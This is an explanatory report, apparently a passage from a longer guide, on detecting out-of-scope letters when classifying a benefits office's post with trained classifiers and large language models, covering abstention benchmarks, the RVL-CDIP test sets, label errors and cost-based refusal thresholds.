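Variety in the outliers matters more than their number. When Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a ten-category network to 10 other categories, average precision, a measure of detection, was 78.5%. With 30 categories it was 85.1%, and further categories added almost nothing. Cutting the outlier collection from tens of millions of images to 50,000 made a negligible difference. An office with time to gather 600 letters would do better with 20 letters of each of 30 kinds than with 600 summonses. Outliers should also resemble real post in superficial ways. If every outlier lacks an address block and a reference number, the classifier can learn to identify outliers by those missing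 features and ignore the content.

The same team trained an extra "reject" label on outliers and found that it detected unfamiliar inputs less well than outlier exposure on the ordinary labels. An office may still prefer an "other" label for a few document types it receives every week, because a clerk can understand the label and staff can add examples to it. Outlier exposure suits the many rarer types, but it needs access to the training process, so a buyer has to ask the supplier to do it. Both outlier exposure and the version of AP-OOD that learns from unfamiliar text require somebody to choose the examples.

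### Classifying from a prompt

An office can also sort letters with a large language model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, without training anything. Staff write a prompt with the label names, their definitions and the text of the letter, and the model generates a label. The benefits department's whitemail tools already use label names in a similar way, but with an older and much smaller model.

This changes what "out-of-distribution" means. *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* (2025) points out that suppliers rarely disclose their training data in full. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a letter resembles it. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adds that the boundary is ill-defined for models that work with an open-ended vocabulary instead of a fixed list of categories. A model trained on much of the public internet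 has presumably processed court summonses, coroners' letters and a lot of Polish text.

Two meanings remain useful. A document can be out of scope, which still means that no label on the list fits it and does not depend on the training data. It can also be outside the range of documents on which the office tested its prompt. If staff tested the prompt on 500 typed English letters, the Polish letter is outside that range however much Polish the model has processed, because the office has no evidence of how the prompt handles Polish letters. The scope statement then describes the test set instead of the training set, and the kNN score can likewise measure how close a new letter is to the tested ones.

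There are several ways to get a refusal out of such a system.

| Signal | How the system refuses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "None of these" option | The model picks it from the list | How often it does so varies greatly with the model and the wording |
| Stated confidence | The model writes a number beside its label, and software refuses low ones | The number is generated text, with no fixed link to accuracy |
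| Token probability | Software refuses if the model gave the chosen label's words a low probability | Not every supplier returns it, and a wrong label can have a high one |
| Agreement | Software submits the letter several times and refuses if the labels differ | The model can repeat the same wrong label, and each repeat costs money |

A "none" option is easy to write. In the sample prompt in *Text Meets Topology* (2025), each category has a number, which the model should give if the text "clearly belongs" to that category, and one more number covers everything else. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) also defines the out-of-scope label in the prompt. For the post room, that definition could name court papers and notices of death, so that the model does not have to infer what is out of scope from five label names.

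### How well a "none" option works

*Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) reports one of the better results. Its system uses Claude Opus 4.7 to draft a list of categories for a collection of texts. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, then receives each text with the category names and descriptions, and returns one category or "none". One test used CLINC150, a public set of short requests to a digital assistant, in which 1,000 of the 5,500 requests fit none of the 150 official categories. The model correctly returned "none" for 891 of those 1,000 and wrongly returned it for 96 of the other 4,500.

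At those rates, the post room would catch 178 of its 200 out-of-scope letters a day and refuse 209 letters that belonged in a queue. The invented detector in the first section, with an FPR95 of 50%, caught 100 out-of-scope letters and wrongly refused 490 others. But the requests in CLINC150 average 40 characters, and a letter can run to three pages. The dataset has been public since 2019, so GPT-5-mini may have trained on it. The system also drafted its categories from the same collection it was tested on, whereas an office has to write its labels before the unexpected letters arrive.

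Results were much less favourable in a test with plausible wrong options. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with an option to abstain. In one condition the correct answer was on the list, and in the other a wrong answer replaced it, as when a classifier is given a summons and none of its five labels applies. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The largest increases were 11.1 points for ChatGPT Astra and 10.8 for Claude Fable 5.1, and the other six models showed no statistically significant change.

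The models differed far more in how often they abstained when the correct answer was listed, from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for Astra. Abstaining therefore reflects a model's general caution more than whether the list contains the right answer. Some of that caution may have been justified, since the questions were specialised and a model that can't tell which option is right has reason to abstain. Recognising a hospital report is easier, so an office would probably see fewer needless abstentions.

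The two results are compatible if refusal works well on texts far from every label and badly on those close to a label. The misaddressed school report is probably more like the assistant requests, and the summons is probably more like the Arctic questions.

### Models that answer anyway

The widest test of abstention uses questions rather than documents. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer because the answer is unknown, the premise is false, or a necessary detail is missing. They made some of these by deleting the background from ordinary science and mathematics problems and keeping only the final question. A scanned letter with its first half missing presents a similar problem.

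The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama, and measured how often each one abstained when it should have. The rates ranged from nearly 100% on one dataset of unknown facts to almost zero on a medical one. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well, so using a bigger model did not solve the problem.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did worse. Two of them abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often filled in the missing information and gave a definite final answer, even though their intermediate steps contained more expressions of doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found a similar mismatch, in which a model's answer failed to reflect that a problem had no solution even though its internal state did.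 An office could use software to search the intermediate steps for doubts, but when Kirichenko and colleagues counted those doubts as abstentions, more of the abstentions were unwarranted.

These figures contain some measurement error, because another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked. A classifier that must return a label or "none" avoids this problem. The models tested are also old by now. The Arctic questions do cover current models, and suggest that these still often choose an answer when none is right. But those questions are all of one narrow unanswerable kind, so they can't show whether current models would get similar results on the rest of AbstentionBench.

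Giving a model an explicit option to abstain helps. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), three Claude models worked on 18 data-analysis tasks, sometimes after the researchers had withdrawn the data. Adding the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer" raised a measure of the models' sensitivity to the withdrawal from 0.25 to 0.44. Every classification prompt should include a "none" option, even if it catches only some of the documents that fit no label, because without one the model has to choose a wrong label for those documents, just as a softmax over five labels does.

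### Confidence that does not fall with the evidence

Confidence thresholds can work well on material similar to what the office used to choose them. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about videos and had it state its confidence in each answer. Accepting nearly all the answers gave an error rate of 23.6%. A stricter threshold, which accepted 63.7% of the answers, cut the error rate to 9.4%.

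Ortiz then reduced each video from about 18 still frames to 6. The median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, and token probabilities behaved the same way. Ortiz concludes that neither signal shows whether the model has enough evidence. The practical harm was limited in this experiment, since the same threshold still gave about 9% errors, though coverage fell to 53.7%. Even so, an office shouldn't take a stated confidence of 0.9 to mean that the whole letter was scanned. The experiment offers no evidence about agreement between repeated answers, because Ortiz used a setting that makes them nearly identical.

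More recent models have the same difficulty. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applied thresholds to the stated confidence of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 2.5 on questions that combined text and images, and also tested groups of models working together. No set-up closed even half the gap to human experts' estimated performance at deciding when to abstain.

An alternative to self-reported confidence is to check the evidence separately. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in a different paper also called *Knowing When Not to Answer*, split a scientific claim into the conditions that must hold for it to be true. A second, smaller model then scores how strongly the source text supports or contradicts each condition. Across six language models, abstaining when those scores were weak substantially reduced errors at moderate coverage. The office's definition of an appeal would split easily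 into three conditions: the sender disputes a decision, this office made it, and the sender wants it changed. A summons might meet the first condition but should fail the other two, and a clerk could see which ones failed. The method may not carry over from scientific abstracts to claimants' letters, so it would need testing first.

### Should a language model replace the trained classifier?

The best argument for replacing a trained classifier with a language model is that the classifier can recognise a document as "other" only if it resembles the examples it was trained on, whereas a language model can apply a written definition to a form that wasn't among them. It could read the heating-grant application, find the name of the scheme and return "none" on the first day. It may also handle many shifted documents that a classifier trained on one office's scans would misclassify. Larson and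 Leach found that image-only classifiers trained on the tobacco pages lost 14 to 28 points of accuracy on documents from other sources, though text classifiers lost only 3 to 4. The next section covers how models without such training did on the same documents. When the office changes a label, staff edit the language model's prompt instead of relabelling thousands of letters.

That argument is strong for documents clearly unrelated to the office's work, but weaker for the summons. The Arctic results suggest that a model will often choose a wrong label when a plausible one is available. A fluent explanation can make the error harder to spot, because a clerk who reads "this letter concerns a hearing about a disputed payment" has less reason to open the letter than one who sees only the label "appeal".

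The wording of the prompt can also change the refusal rate more than the choice of model does. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested robot-planning models on instructions that were impossible, contradictory or otherwise unsuitable. GPT 5.4 Mini declined about 12% of them with a basic prompt and 82% with one that warned it about such cases. For Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, the rate rose from 19% to 92%. An office that tests its prompt carefully can benefit from this, but a well-meant edit, such as a new sentence asking for a label "wherever possible", could undo most of the refusals without producing an error message. Staff should retest the classifier after every edit, on familiar letters as well as out-of-scope ones.

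A supplier's update can have the same effect even if nobody in the office changes the prompt. On the Arctic questions that had a correct answer, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time and the newer Astra 63%. If a supplier switched an office from Sol to Astra and the difference on letters were similar, staff would go from almost no refusals to a backlog overnight. The opposite change would be worse, because staff could mistake fewer refusals for an improvement. The contract should fix the model version and give the office time to repeat its tests before a change. A trained classifier on the office's own computers does not have this problem, since its weights stay the same until someone replaces them.

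Using both models avoids some of these weaknesses. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), a trained classifier handles the texts it is confident about. It passes the rest, with its few most likely labels, to a language model that picks one of those labels or answers "out of scope". Developers don't need to collect outliers for the language model's extra training. They take an ordinary text, remove its correct label from the candidates, and make "out of scope" the right answer. For example, an appeal whose only candidate labels are "new claim", "medical evidence" and "payment query" becomes a training example of a letter that no label fits.

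This arrangement saves money because most texts never reach the language model. The summons wouldn't reach it either, because its top share is 0.95. An office that worries most about confident errors would have to run both models on every letter and send a clerk any letter that they label differently or for which the language model returns "none". That takes 10,000 model calls a day in the invented post room, and the summons still gets through if both models label it an appeal.

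## Testing a detector on documents it should refuse

Before putting a system into use, an office can estimate how often it will label letters like the summons instead of abstaining. To do this, the office needs to test the system on a collection of summonses, coroners' letters and other out-of-scope documents. Accuracy on ordinary letters held back from training doesn't measure this, because every one of those letters fits a label.

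### Collecting the test letters

The best source of out-of-scope letters is a random sample of the real intake, sorted by clerks who know the label definitions. In the invented post room, about 2% of letters are out of scope, so clerks would have to read 5,000 letters to find 100. If the detector accepted half of them, its true acceptance rate could be from about 40% to 60%. With 300 out-of-scope letters, the range narrows to 44–56%, but clerks would have to read 15,000 letters to find them. At 20 seconds each, that takes about 83 hours.

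Staff can add letters that came back from the wrong queue, as long as they report them separately. They should not use the classifier's uncertainty to choose letters, because that would fill the test with the out-of-scope letters that are easiest to refuse and leave out the summons.

The office groups the shifted letters it collects into photographed forms, letters in Polish, and the first copies of a redesigned form. A clerk gives each letter its correct label. The office also needs enough of these letters, because FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring 5% of in-scope documents. With 100 shifted letters, the five lowest-scoring ones set the threshold, and a single unusual letter can move it.

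Holding out a whole document type gives the office many more test letters. Developers remove every appeal from the training data, train the classifier on the other four labels, and count how many appeals the detector refuses. They repeat this for each of the other labels. The held-out letters come from the same scanners and claimants as the rest, so the detector cannot pick them out by their appearance. However, each round tests a slightly different classifier from the one the office will use.

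If developers split a year's letters at random, copies of the same circular end up in both the training and the test data. Larson and Leach found that 35% of the test pages in the tobacco-litigation benchmark, and 82% of those from specifications, had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. A detector will find little unfamiliar in such pages because it was trained on nearly the same ones. Training on letters from January to September and testing on those from October to December removes most of these copies, apart from standard forms, and shows how the system handles whatever changed in the autumn.

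The office should also divide its test letters in two. Developers use one part to compare scores and choose settings, and nobody uses the other until the final test. If they try ten scores on the same 300 letters and report the best result, that result is partly luck.

The report should list results for shifted and out-of-scope letters separately. Suppose a detector refuses 80 of 100 letters of each kind. A supplier who counts both as "out-of-distribution" can advertise 80% detection. Separate results would show that the detector refuses 80% of the out-of-scope letters, as it should, but also 80% of the shifted letters, which have a correct label. A score unrelated to scope could produce the same results.

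| Test letters | Best outcome | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar types from a later period | Correct label | Shares labelled correctly, labelled wrongly and refused |
| Shifted letters, by kind | Correct label, or else refusal | The same three shares for each kind |
| Out-of-scope letters from the random sample | Refusal | Share accepted, and the queue each accepted letter went to |
| Held-out document types | Refusal | Share accepted for each type |

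### Two public sets of pages

Larson and colleagues built two test sets to go with the RVL-CDIP benchmark. RVL-CDIP-N holds shifted pages and RVL-CDIP-O holds out-of-scope ones. They first looked through many pages from each of the benchmark's 16 categories, then searched Google, Bing and DocumentCloud, a public repository with many government and legal files released under freedom of information laws.

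RVL-CDIP-N is meant to contain documents that belong to one of the categories and have nothing to do with tobacco. It has 877 from DocumentCloud and 125 from web searches. RVL-CDIP-O is meant to contain documents that fit none of the categories. It had 3,415 pages in 2022, and the 2026 version has 2,915. Both sets include only the first page of each document, converted to greyscale and scaled to 1,000 pixels on its longer side, as in the original benchmark.

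An office could follow the same steps, but these sets are easier than real post in one respect. Larson and colleagues kept only clear-cut examples of each category in RVL-CDIP-N, whereas the post room also receives ambiguous documents, such as appeals that dwell on an illness. The set also covers only 12 of the 16 categories, and its 184 résumés and 176 handwritten pages far outnumber its 33 emails, which are too few for a result on emails alone to mean much.

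### From familiar scans to shifted pages

Larson and Leach's October 2026 results include 13 classifiers trained on the benchmark with its original labels. Larson and Leach compared the same out-of-scope pages with two sets of in-scope pages: the benchmark's own 40,000 test pages, which look like the training data, and the 1,002 shifted pages. The second comparison is closer to office use, where both the letters to accept and the letters to refuse may differ from anything in training.

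The table gives the results for the energy score.

| Classifier | AUROC, familiar pages | AUROC, shifted pages | FPR95, familiar pages | FPR95, shifted pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five older image networks | 0.85–0.93 | 0.59–0.67 | 42–63% | 91–94% |
| DocXClassifier (image) | 0.81 | 0.63 | 67% | 92% |
| DiT, two sizes (image) | 0.83–0.89 | 0.73–0.76 | 50–56% | 84–85% |
| Donut (image) | 0.96 | 0.84 | 20% | 75% |
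| BERT (text) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 89% | 65% |
| RoBERTa (text) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 87% | 60% |
| LayoutLM (text and word positions) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 83% | 59.5% |
| LayoutLMv3 (text, positions and image) | 0.91 | 0.84 | 39% | 74% |

On familiar pages all 13 models look usable, with AUROC between 0.81 and 0.96 under either the top share or the energy score. On shifted pages the five older image networks drop to between 0.59 and 0.67, not far above chance (0.5), while the text models barely change. A buyer who saw only the results for familiar pages would rank VGG-16, one of the five, above RoBERTa, although VGG-16 is far worse on shifted pages.

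Even the text models are too weak to rely on. At the threshold that keeps 95% of the shifted pages, LayoutLM has the best result in the table but still accepts 59.5% of the out-of-scope pages.

Larson and Leach also tried two further scores. MaxLogit gave almost the same results as energy for nearly every trained model. The other, GEN, uses all the shares:

$$s_{\text{GEN}}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i^{\gamma}\,(1-s_i)^{\gamma}$$

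They set γ to 0.1, which gives small shares much more weight. A share of 0.001 contributes about 0.50 to the sum, and a share of 0.00001 about 0.32. Two pages with a top share of 0.99 can therefore get different scores, depending on how the other labels split the remaining 0.01. With GEN, LayoutLM accepted 59.1% of the out-of-scope pages, so the best result hardly changed.

Scores with similar AUROC can perform very differently at the threshold an office would use. On familiar pages, LayoutLM's AUROC varied by 0.011 across the four scores, but the share of out-of-scope pages it accepted ranged from 58% to 83%.

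Recording which labels the accepted pages receive is also useful. Larson and colleagues found that most of their trained models relatively often labelled out-of-scope pages as advertisement, presentation, scientific publication or résumé. In a post room, counting these labels would show which queue needs the closest checking. They also compared the labels from pairs of models and found that the models agreed more often on shifted pages than on out-of-scope ones, which is some support for treating disagreement within an ensemble as a reason to refuse.

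### What the image networks recognised

Larson and Leach think the image networks overfitted to the look of the benchmark's scans. Most out-of-scope pages are clean digital files, so a network that assigns high confidence to grainy old scans and lower confidence to everything else does well in the first comparison. In the second comparison, the in-scope pages are mostly clean too, and the advantage disappears. Text models do not use the page's appearance, which would explain why their performance changes little between the two comparisons.

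About 92% of the benchmark's pages carry an identification code stamped on them during the litigation. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, image models trained with codes became worse at telling those pages from out-of-scope ones, and their AUROC fell by 2 to 8 percentage points. For the same networks trained without codes, AUROC changed by less than one point. The models trained with codes had therefore been relying partly on the stamp, which is unrelated to document type, to separate the two groups.

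Some of the 2022 results fit less well. If the networks did poorly on clean pages only because those pages lacked scanner noise, adding noise should have helped. Larson and colleagues tried this with a program that imitates poor scanning, and it typically made little difference. They also tested LayoutLMv2, which processes text as well as the page image. Its AUROC on shifted pages was only 0.62 to 0.66, about the same as the image networks. Processing the words was not enough to prevent the low score, but LayoutLMv2 is not a clean counterexample because it also relies on the image and its text came from a weaker OCR engine.

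Accuracy on the shifted pages accounts for more of the pattern. The table lists it beside AUROC for the top share.

| Model | Shifted pages labelled correctly | AUROC, shifted against out-of-scope |
|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv2 (2022 test) | 56% | 0.62 |
| AlexNet | 61% | 0.64 |
| DiT-base | 71% | 0.71 |
| CLIP, not trained on the benchmark | 83% | 0.81 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 84% | 0.83 |
| RoBERTa | 89% | 0.82 |
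| SigLIP 2, not trained on the benchmark | 93% | 0.92 |

A model that cannot classify a shifted page tends to give it a low confidence score, just as it might for sheet music. The models that best separate shifted pages from sheet music are mostly the ones that can label the shifted pages correctly. On this reading, an image network's dependence on old scans lowers its accuracy, which in turn leads to poor refusals.

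CLIP, SigLIP 2 and two similar models, ALIGN and SigLIP, served as a control because none of them trained on the benchmark's labels. With the top share as the score, their results were the reverse of the image networks'. AUROC was 0.62 to 0.71 when the in-scope pages were the old scans and 0.81 to 0.92 when they were the shifted pages. The four models labelled only 44–56% of the old scans correctly, compared with 83–93% of the shifted pages. So old scans are easier to tell from out-of-scope pages for a model that trained on old scans, but they are not inherently easier.

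For an office, SigLIP 2's FPR95 is the more practical result. At the threshold that keeps 95% of the shifted pages, it accepted 37% of the out-of-scope pages with the top share and 24.5% with GEN, both well below the best trained model's 59.5%. With the energy score it accepted 80%, so whether the model is useful depends on the score. Both sets of test pages came from public websites, so a model trained on web images might have had some of them in its training data.

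Other models without training on the benchmark also labelled the shifted pages fairly well. Four language models given only the OCR text and the category names were right on 78–88% of them. Jev, a commercial model for choosing among listed options, was right on 95% when given the page image. These figures are strong evidence that an office without much training data should include such a model in its tests.

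### Wrong labels in the training data

A detector learns from its training set which documents to treat as familiar, so it also learns from the set's labelling errors. Seven volunteer undergraduates spent about two years checking all 400,000 labels in the benchmark against definitions that Larson and Leach had written. They judged 10.5% of the labels wrong. This total includes 3.8% where another category was correct, 1.5% where more than one category applied, and 5.2% where no category fitted.

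That last group, some 20,700 pages, matters most for refusal because each page is out of scope but carries an in-scope label, and training rewards the classifier for assigning that label confidently. The post-room equivalent would be a training set in which one letter in twenty was a summons, a school report or something similar, filed under one of the five labels because every letter needed one.

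The label was wrong for 31% of the letters but only 1.5% of the résumés. Most of the letters that received a corrected label were actually memos.

Larson and Leach then removed the pages with no single correct label, corrected the other labeling errors, and retrained the models. LayoutLMv3's AUROC for separating shifted pages from out-of-scope pages rose from 0.832 to 0.924, averaged over three training runs. The image networks gained 0.08 to 0.10 but reached only 0.70 to 0.79. Changing the detection score had not produced a gain that large for any trained text model, so checking labels is a good early use of an office's time.

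Individual runs varied a lot around these averages. In one pair of single runs, LayoutLMv3's score rose only from 0.827 to 0.876, and LayoutLM's fell from 0.834 to 0.802, although LayoutLM's three-run average rose by 0.09. An office that retrains once and finds no improvement may just have had an unlucky run.

After the labels were corrected, the average top share on out-of-scope pages rose in all nine pairs of single runs. For LayoutLMv3 it rose from 0.83 to 0.88, while the average on shifted pages, which the model should accept, rose from 0.96 to 0.99. AUROC usually improved because confidence on the shifted pages also rose, enough to rank more of them above the out-of-scope pages. If the office keeps its old threshold after retraining on the corrected labels, the classifier will probably accept more out-of-scope letters than before.

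Much of LayoutLMv3's improvement in accuracy came from handwriting. It recognised 16% to 31% of the 176 handwritten pages in RVL-CDIP-N with the original labels, and 93% with corrected labels. Before the correction, those pages probably made up much of the low-scoring in-scope group that kept the threshold low. The effect of correcting labels on an office's own letters would depend on whether its labels had a similar weakness.

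Software that looks for label errors is a poor substitute for this checking. One common method, which flags labels that disagree with a trained model's predictions, found only between 10.5% and 22.8% of the wrong labels in the benchmark's test set, because the model had learned the same mistakes from the training set. A human review of a sample works much better. An earlier check of 1,000 training pages per category found an error rate of 8.1%, not counting pages that fitted several categories, and the full review of the training set found 9.0%. The post room could therefore learn most of what it needs by checking a few thousand letters.

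### Near and far outliers

A far outlier is an out-of-scope document that looks nothing like the training data, such as sheet music sent to a benefits office. A near outlier resembles the documents under one of the labels, as the summons resembles an appeal. Almost any detector can score well on a test made up of far outliers.

RVL-CDIP-O mixes near and far outliers without marking which is which. Larson and Leach describe other approaches. Gu, Ming and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Document Out-of-Distribution Detection*, left letters, forms, scientific reports and presentations out of the training data and used them as out-of-scope pages. These are near outliers, since they come from the same archive and carry the same stamps as the pages the classifier should accept. The researchers also used scientific posters and shop receipts, which come from elsewhere and look different.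 Sheikh and colleagues (2025) collected about 38,000 images from the web, roughly half in five of the benchmark's categories and the rest in five categories it lacks, including certificates and menus.

Holding out categories tests near outliers but includes no shifted pages, so it would not penalise a detector that refused every clean digital file. Sheikh and colleagues' collection has many shifted and out-of-scope images, but a casework office is unlikely to receive photographs of menus by mistake. An office that can run only one kind of out-of-scope test should use near outliers from its own post, because they do harm unnoticed.

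The best score can also depend on how a text differs from the training data. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) compared classifier confidence with the probability that a language model gives the text. Language-model probability was better at detecting a change of style or source, and classifier confidence was better at detecting new topic categories. In a post room, the aim is mostly to refuse new categories and accept new styles, so a high detection rate on texts in a new style may be a warning sign.

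### Making shifted pages by altering old ones

An office that cannot find enough letters unlike the classifier's training data can make some. In *Do-GOOD*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) altered ordinary document pages without changing the correct answer. They placed a page's text on a natural photograph, warped the page as if it had been photographed by hand, and merged the boxes that mark where text sits. They also swapped words for similar ones and deleted characters, turning "houses" into "hoses", to imitate OCR errors.

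Altering pages has a clear advantage over collecting them, because developers can compare each altered page with its original. If the system labels the original correctly but refuses the altered copy, they know which change was responsible. They would have to guess whether the language or the photograph caused the system to refuse a Polish letter photographed on a kitchen table.

Removing an input altogether gives similar information. In experiments by He and colleagues, LayoutLMv3 extracted information from documents with half, three quarters and then all of the page image blanked out, and its results barely changed. The model therefore relied on the words and their positions for that task. An office could blank out letterheads and stamps and check whether its detector's familiarity scores drop.

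Altered pages cannot replace real ones. A post room is unlikely to receive a letter printed over a photograph of a beach. Adding scanner noise was harmless in the 2022 tests, which shows that the obvious alteration may not be the one that matters. Altered pages are most useful for finding causes once real letters unlike the training data have revealed a problem.

### Mistakes that change the result

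Gu and colleagues used shop receipts as out-of-scope documents in their test, but Larson and Leach point out that the benchmark's "budget" category contains receipts. Sheikh and colleagues made the same kind of mistake by including the business cards mentioned in the first section in their collection. Neither team had category definitions to check against.

When test pages are wrongly marked out of scope, a detector that correctly accepts them is scored as making errors. Suppose a test has 200 "out-of-scope" pages, but 40 of them are receipts that fit one of the classifier's labels. The detector accepts all 40 and labels them correctly, and it also accepts 20 of the other 160. Its measured error rate is 30%, although it wrongly accepted only 12.5% of the pages it should have refused. A detector that made the same 20 errors but also refused the receipts would score better, even though it would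 be less useful to the office.

Held-out categories have the same problem where labels overlap. The full review moved 3,253 of the benchmark's 25,000 letters to the memo category. If developers hold out "letter" under the original labels, about 13% of the pages they treat as out of scope are memos, which the classifier still has a label for. In the post room, developers who hold out appeals would first have to remove letters that could equally count as medical evidence.

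Label errors among the in-scope pages distort the scores just as much. Of the 40,000 familiar test pages in the main comparison, 2,511 fit no category. A perfect detector would rank the other 37,489 highest, but FPR95 is measured with 95% of the 40,000 accepted, or 38,000 pages, so the detector must also accept 511 pages it should refuse. If the pages in RVL-CDIP-O scored like those 2,511, the detector would accept about 20% of them too, and its AUROC would be 0.97 instead of 1. Such errors may be one reason three text models accepted more than 80% of out-of-scope pages in the familiar comparison but fewer in the shifted one, for which Larson and colleagues had selected only clear-cut pages.

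Sometimes an irrelevant detail identifies the out-of-scope pages. The released images in RVL-CDIP-O are in colour, while the benchmark's are grey, so Larson and Leach converted everything to greyscale before testing so that a model could not separate the sets by colour alone. Other differences are harder to remove. In 2022, web searches supplied about 60% of the out-of-scope pages but only 12% of the shifted ones. Since the web pages were more often digital originals, about 83% of the out-of-scope set had never been on paper, compared with about 69% of the shifted set. An office can avoid much of this difference by taking in-scope and out-of-scope letters from the same weeks and scanners.

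### Language models with a "none" option

Larson and Leach also gave the out-of-scope pages to four language models from 2023–2025, with "none of the above" as a seventeenth choice. They instructed the models to use it only when no category fitted, and to pick the likelier category when two could fit. They tried three versions of the prompt, one with only category names, one with definitions based on the benchmark's contents, and one with dictionary-style definitions.

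| Model | Names only | Definitions from the benchmark | Dictionary-style definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3% | 7% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 13% | 8% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37% | 52% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 62% | 51% | 64% |

These are the shares of out-of-scope pages that each model refused. Llama 4 Maverick assigned a category to nearly all of them, although it was the most accurate of the four models on the shifted pages. Two of the models refused fewer pages when given the benchmark's category definitions. Those definitions include odd contents such as cheque stubs and campaign contribution requests, which may give a model more ways to fit a page into a category.

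Mistral 7B often answered with a label that was not on the list, such as "legal_document". Larson and Leach counted this as a refusal, which is reasonable because the model had not matched the document to any listed category. An office would have to build the same rule into its software. If the program instead picked the nearest valid label, it would misclassify a document that the model had correctly refused, without alerting anyone.

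Larson and Leach did not measure how often the models chose "none" for pages that did fit a category, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The figures show only how readily each model refuses, and comparing Qwen's 64% with the trained models' FPR95 cannot show which system is better. A useful test of a "none" option includes both in-scope and out-of-scope letters in the same batch, as the test on requests to a digital assistant did in the previous section.

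### Whether the scores measure scope at all

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that improving the usual scores cannot solve the problem. Confidence scores measure how easily the classifier can choose between its labels, and distance scores measure how unusual a document's features are. The office wants to know whether any of the labels applies, and neither kind of score measures that.

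Even when computed correctly, a confidence score accepts the summons because "appeal" is an easy choice among the five labels, and a distance score may refuse the Polish letter although "medical evidence" is the correct label for it.

The results after label correction are good evidence for this view. The retrained models became better at labelling shifted pages, but also more confident about pages that fit no label. If the top share measured whether a page fits any label, the models should have become less confident about those pages.

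A score can be useful without measuring scope directly, provided it correlates with scope strongly enough. SigLIP 2 with GEN refused about three quarters of the out-of-scope pages while keeping 95% of the shifted ones, which would be useful to an office. But the correlation holds only for the kinds of document in the test, so this result gives no assurance that the detector will refuse heating-grant forms when people start sending them to the benefits office.

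Another reply is that FPR95 requires a system to accept 95% of the shifted pages, whether or not it labels them correctly. In the run behind the 59.5% figure, LayoutLM labelled about 90% correctly, so it could reach 95% only by accepting some mislabelled pages that an office would rather refuse. Selective risk gives credit for refusing them, which makes the classifier's confidence in its own label relevant. This reply is persuasive for shifted letters, where low confidence and error tend to go together, but it does not help with the summons, which the classifier labels with high confidence.

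The remaining option is to give the system examples of out-of-scope letters or written definitions, which add information about scope that the labels do not contain. Li and colleagues do not think training on outliers removes the mismatch. Giving a language model a definition of each label comes closest to answering the office's actual question, but in the tests above this approach refused between 7% and 64% of the out-of-scope pages, depending on the model and the definitions.

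## Setting the refusal threshold, and what can be guaranteed

Familiarity and confidence scores only rank letters. Somebody still has to choose the score below which the system refuses, and the right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong label does compared with how much of a clerk's time a refusal takes.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a wrong label costs the benefits office £50, counting the harm to the claimant and the work of putting it right, and a clerk's review costs £2. If the classifier's label is correct with probability p, labelling the letter costs £50 × (1 − p) on average. Refusing it costs £2 whatever the letter turns out to be. The system should therefore refuse when

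$$50\,(1-p) > 2, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 1-\frac{2}{50} = 0.96$$

This is Chow's rule, the reject option mentioned in the first section. The threshold is always one minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an error. On the ten invented letters, a threshold of 0.96 leaves only two for the classifier, but the eight reviews cost £16, whereas four reviews and two errors at a threshold of 0.85 cost £108.

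Chow's rule depends only on the ratio of these costs, which a manager can estimate by asking how many letters a clerk should be willing to read to prevent one wrong label. An answer of 25 gives the threshold of 96%, and an answer of 100 gives 99%. The manager therefore does not need to put a figure on each cost, which Geifman and El-Yaniv objected that offices often cannot do sensibly.

The calculation assumes that clerks make no mistakes. If they misroute 1% of the letters they review, each review costs another 50p on average, and the threshold drops to 95%.

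### Costs that differ by label

A payment query in the change-of-circumstances queue may lose a day. An appeal in the payment queue may miss its deadline. With costs this different, the system needs the probability of every label, not only the top one. The average cost of giving a letter label i is

$$\text{cost}(i) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} C_{ij}\,p_j$$

where p_j is the probability that the correct label is j, and C_ij is the cost of giving label i to such a letter. C_ij is zero if i and j are the same. The system picks the label with the lowest cost and refuses if even that cost is more than a review.

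Suppose labelling an appeal as a payment query costs £400, and any other mislabelling in this example costs £10. If a letter is 97% likely to be a payment query and 3% likely to be an appeal, labelling it a payment query costs £12 on average, so the system sends it to a clerk. If a letter is 90% likely to be a payment query and 10% likely to be a change of circumstances, the same label costs £1 on average, so the system applies it. The system refuses the 97% letter and labels the 90% one, which no single threshold on the probability of the most likely label could do.

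The label with the lowest average cost can also differ from the most likely one. Filing the first letter as an appeal would cost £9.70 on average. If a review cost £15, the appeals queue would be the cheapest option, even though the letter is almost certainly a payment query.

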